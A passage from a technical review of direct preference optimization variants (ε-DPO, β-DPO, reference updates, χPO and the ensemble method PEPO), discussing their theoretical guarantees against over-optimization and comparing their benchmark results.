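On separable data, such a rule weakens the penalty further as training fits the pairs. Once every pair has a positive gap, β falls at every step, halving in about 70 steps at ε = 0.01. This shrinks the margin βh, which restores the gradient weight much as a reference update does. Neither ε-DPO nor β-DPO creates a finite optimum, because there is none on separable data at any positive β.

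The benchmark results are nevertheless good. All the methods below started from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3% | 37.9% | 32.6% |
| β-DPO | 43.4% | 38.2% | not reported |
| Soft reference updates | 43.5% | 46.8% | 34.7% |
| Hard reference updates | 42.8% | 47.2% | 32.4% |
| ε-DPO | 46.4% | 44.9% | 36.7% |

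Lee and colleagues took the other methods' scores from earlier papers, so small differences may reflect details of the training setup. They ran a more controlled comparison using Gemma 2 2B and Anthropic's dialogue data, with four starting values of β. Both kinds of reference update moved the policy further from the original model than DPO did, and neither matched the quality of ε-DPO at the same KL divergence.

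### An ensemble that does not need the data distribution

The guarantee for χPO requires responses from the reference model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* removes this requirement with a method called PEPO. It splits the preference data into L separate subsets and trains one policy on each with the loss

−log σ(m + λ), with λ > 0

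When generating text, PEPO gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any of the L policies assigns to it, after a correction for each prompt. A response that is likely under only one policy therefore gains little probability.

The theorem covers problems with a finite list of prompts and responses and a separate parameter for each combination. PEPO's shortfall in the RLHF objective relative to a comparison policy is at most about

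√(C · exp(R_max) · X · A² / n)

where X is the number of prompts, A is the number of responses and n is the number of pairs. Logarithmic factors are left out. As with χPO, only the comparison policy's coverage C matters, but C now measures coverage by the actual data. The factor A² makes the bound useless for language models, which can produce an astronomical number of responses. Extending the guarantee to general policies without knowing the data distribution remains an open problem.

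The theorem does not prove that margins stay finite either, because it considers only policies whose margins are at most 2R_max. Its formula for λ includes the log-odds of the observed win rate, which are infinite when all the labels agree. The language model runs instead use a constant λ of 0.1, and the resulting loss has no finite minimizer. Taking the minimum does not solve this, because if one policy sends a loser's probability to zero, the combined probability is zero too.

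The number of policies also differs between theory and practice. For a single prompt with 20 possible responses and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem requires 32 policies. In a simulation with 20 responses, three worked best, and the language model experiments used two to four.

Those experiments used UltraFeedback for training, and its responses come from many models. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model judged each method's best checkpoint against the initial model.

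| Initial model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with likelihood term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

DPO's win rate rose during the first few passes over the data and then dropped sharply, while PEPO's leveled off when L, the number of policies in its ensemble, was large enough. Part of this stability may come from less training. Every run used batches of 64, and each PEPO policy saw 1/L of the data, so with L = 3 a policy takes as many steps in three passes as DPO takes in one. A comparison at equal numbers of steps would show how much the ensemble itself contributes.

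These results also rely on an approximation that combines the policies token by token. Exact sampling draws a whole response from one policy and accepts it with a probability that depends on how much the other policies agree. The acceptance rate fell towards zero during training, which means the policies kept moving apart. Generating and judging the benchmark answers on one A100 processor took about 80 hours with exact sampling and 1.25 hours with the approximation.
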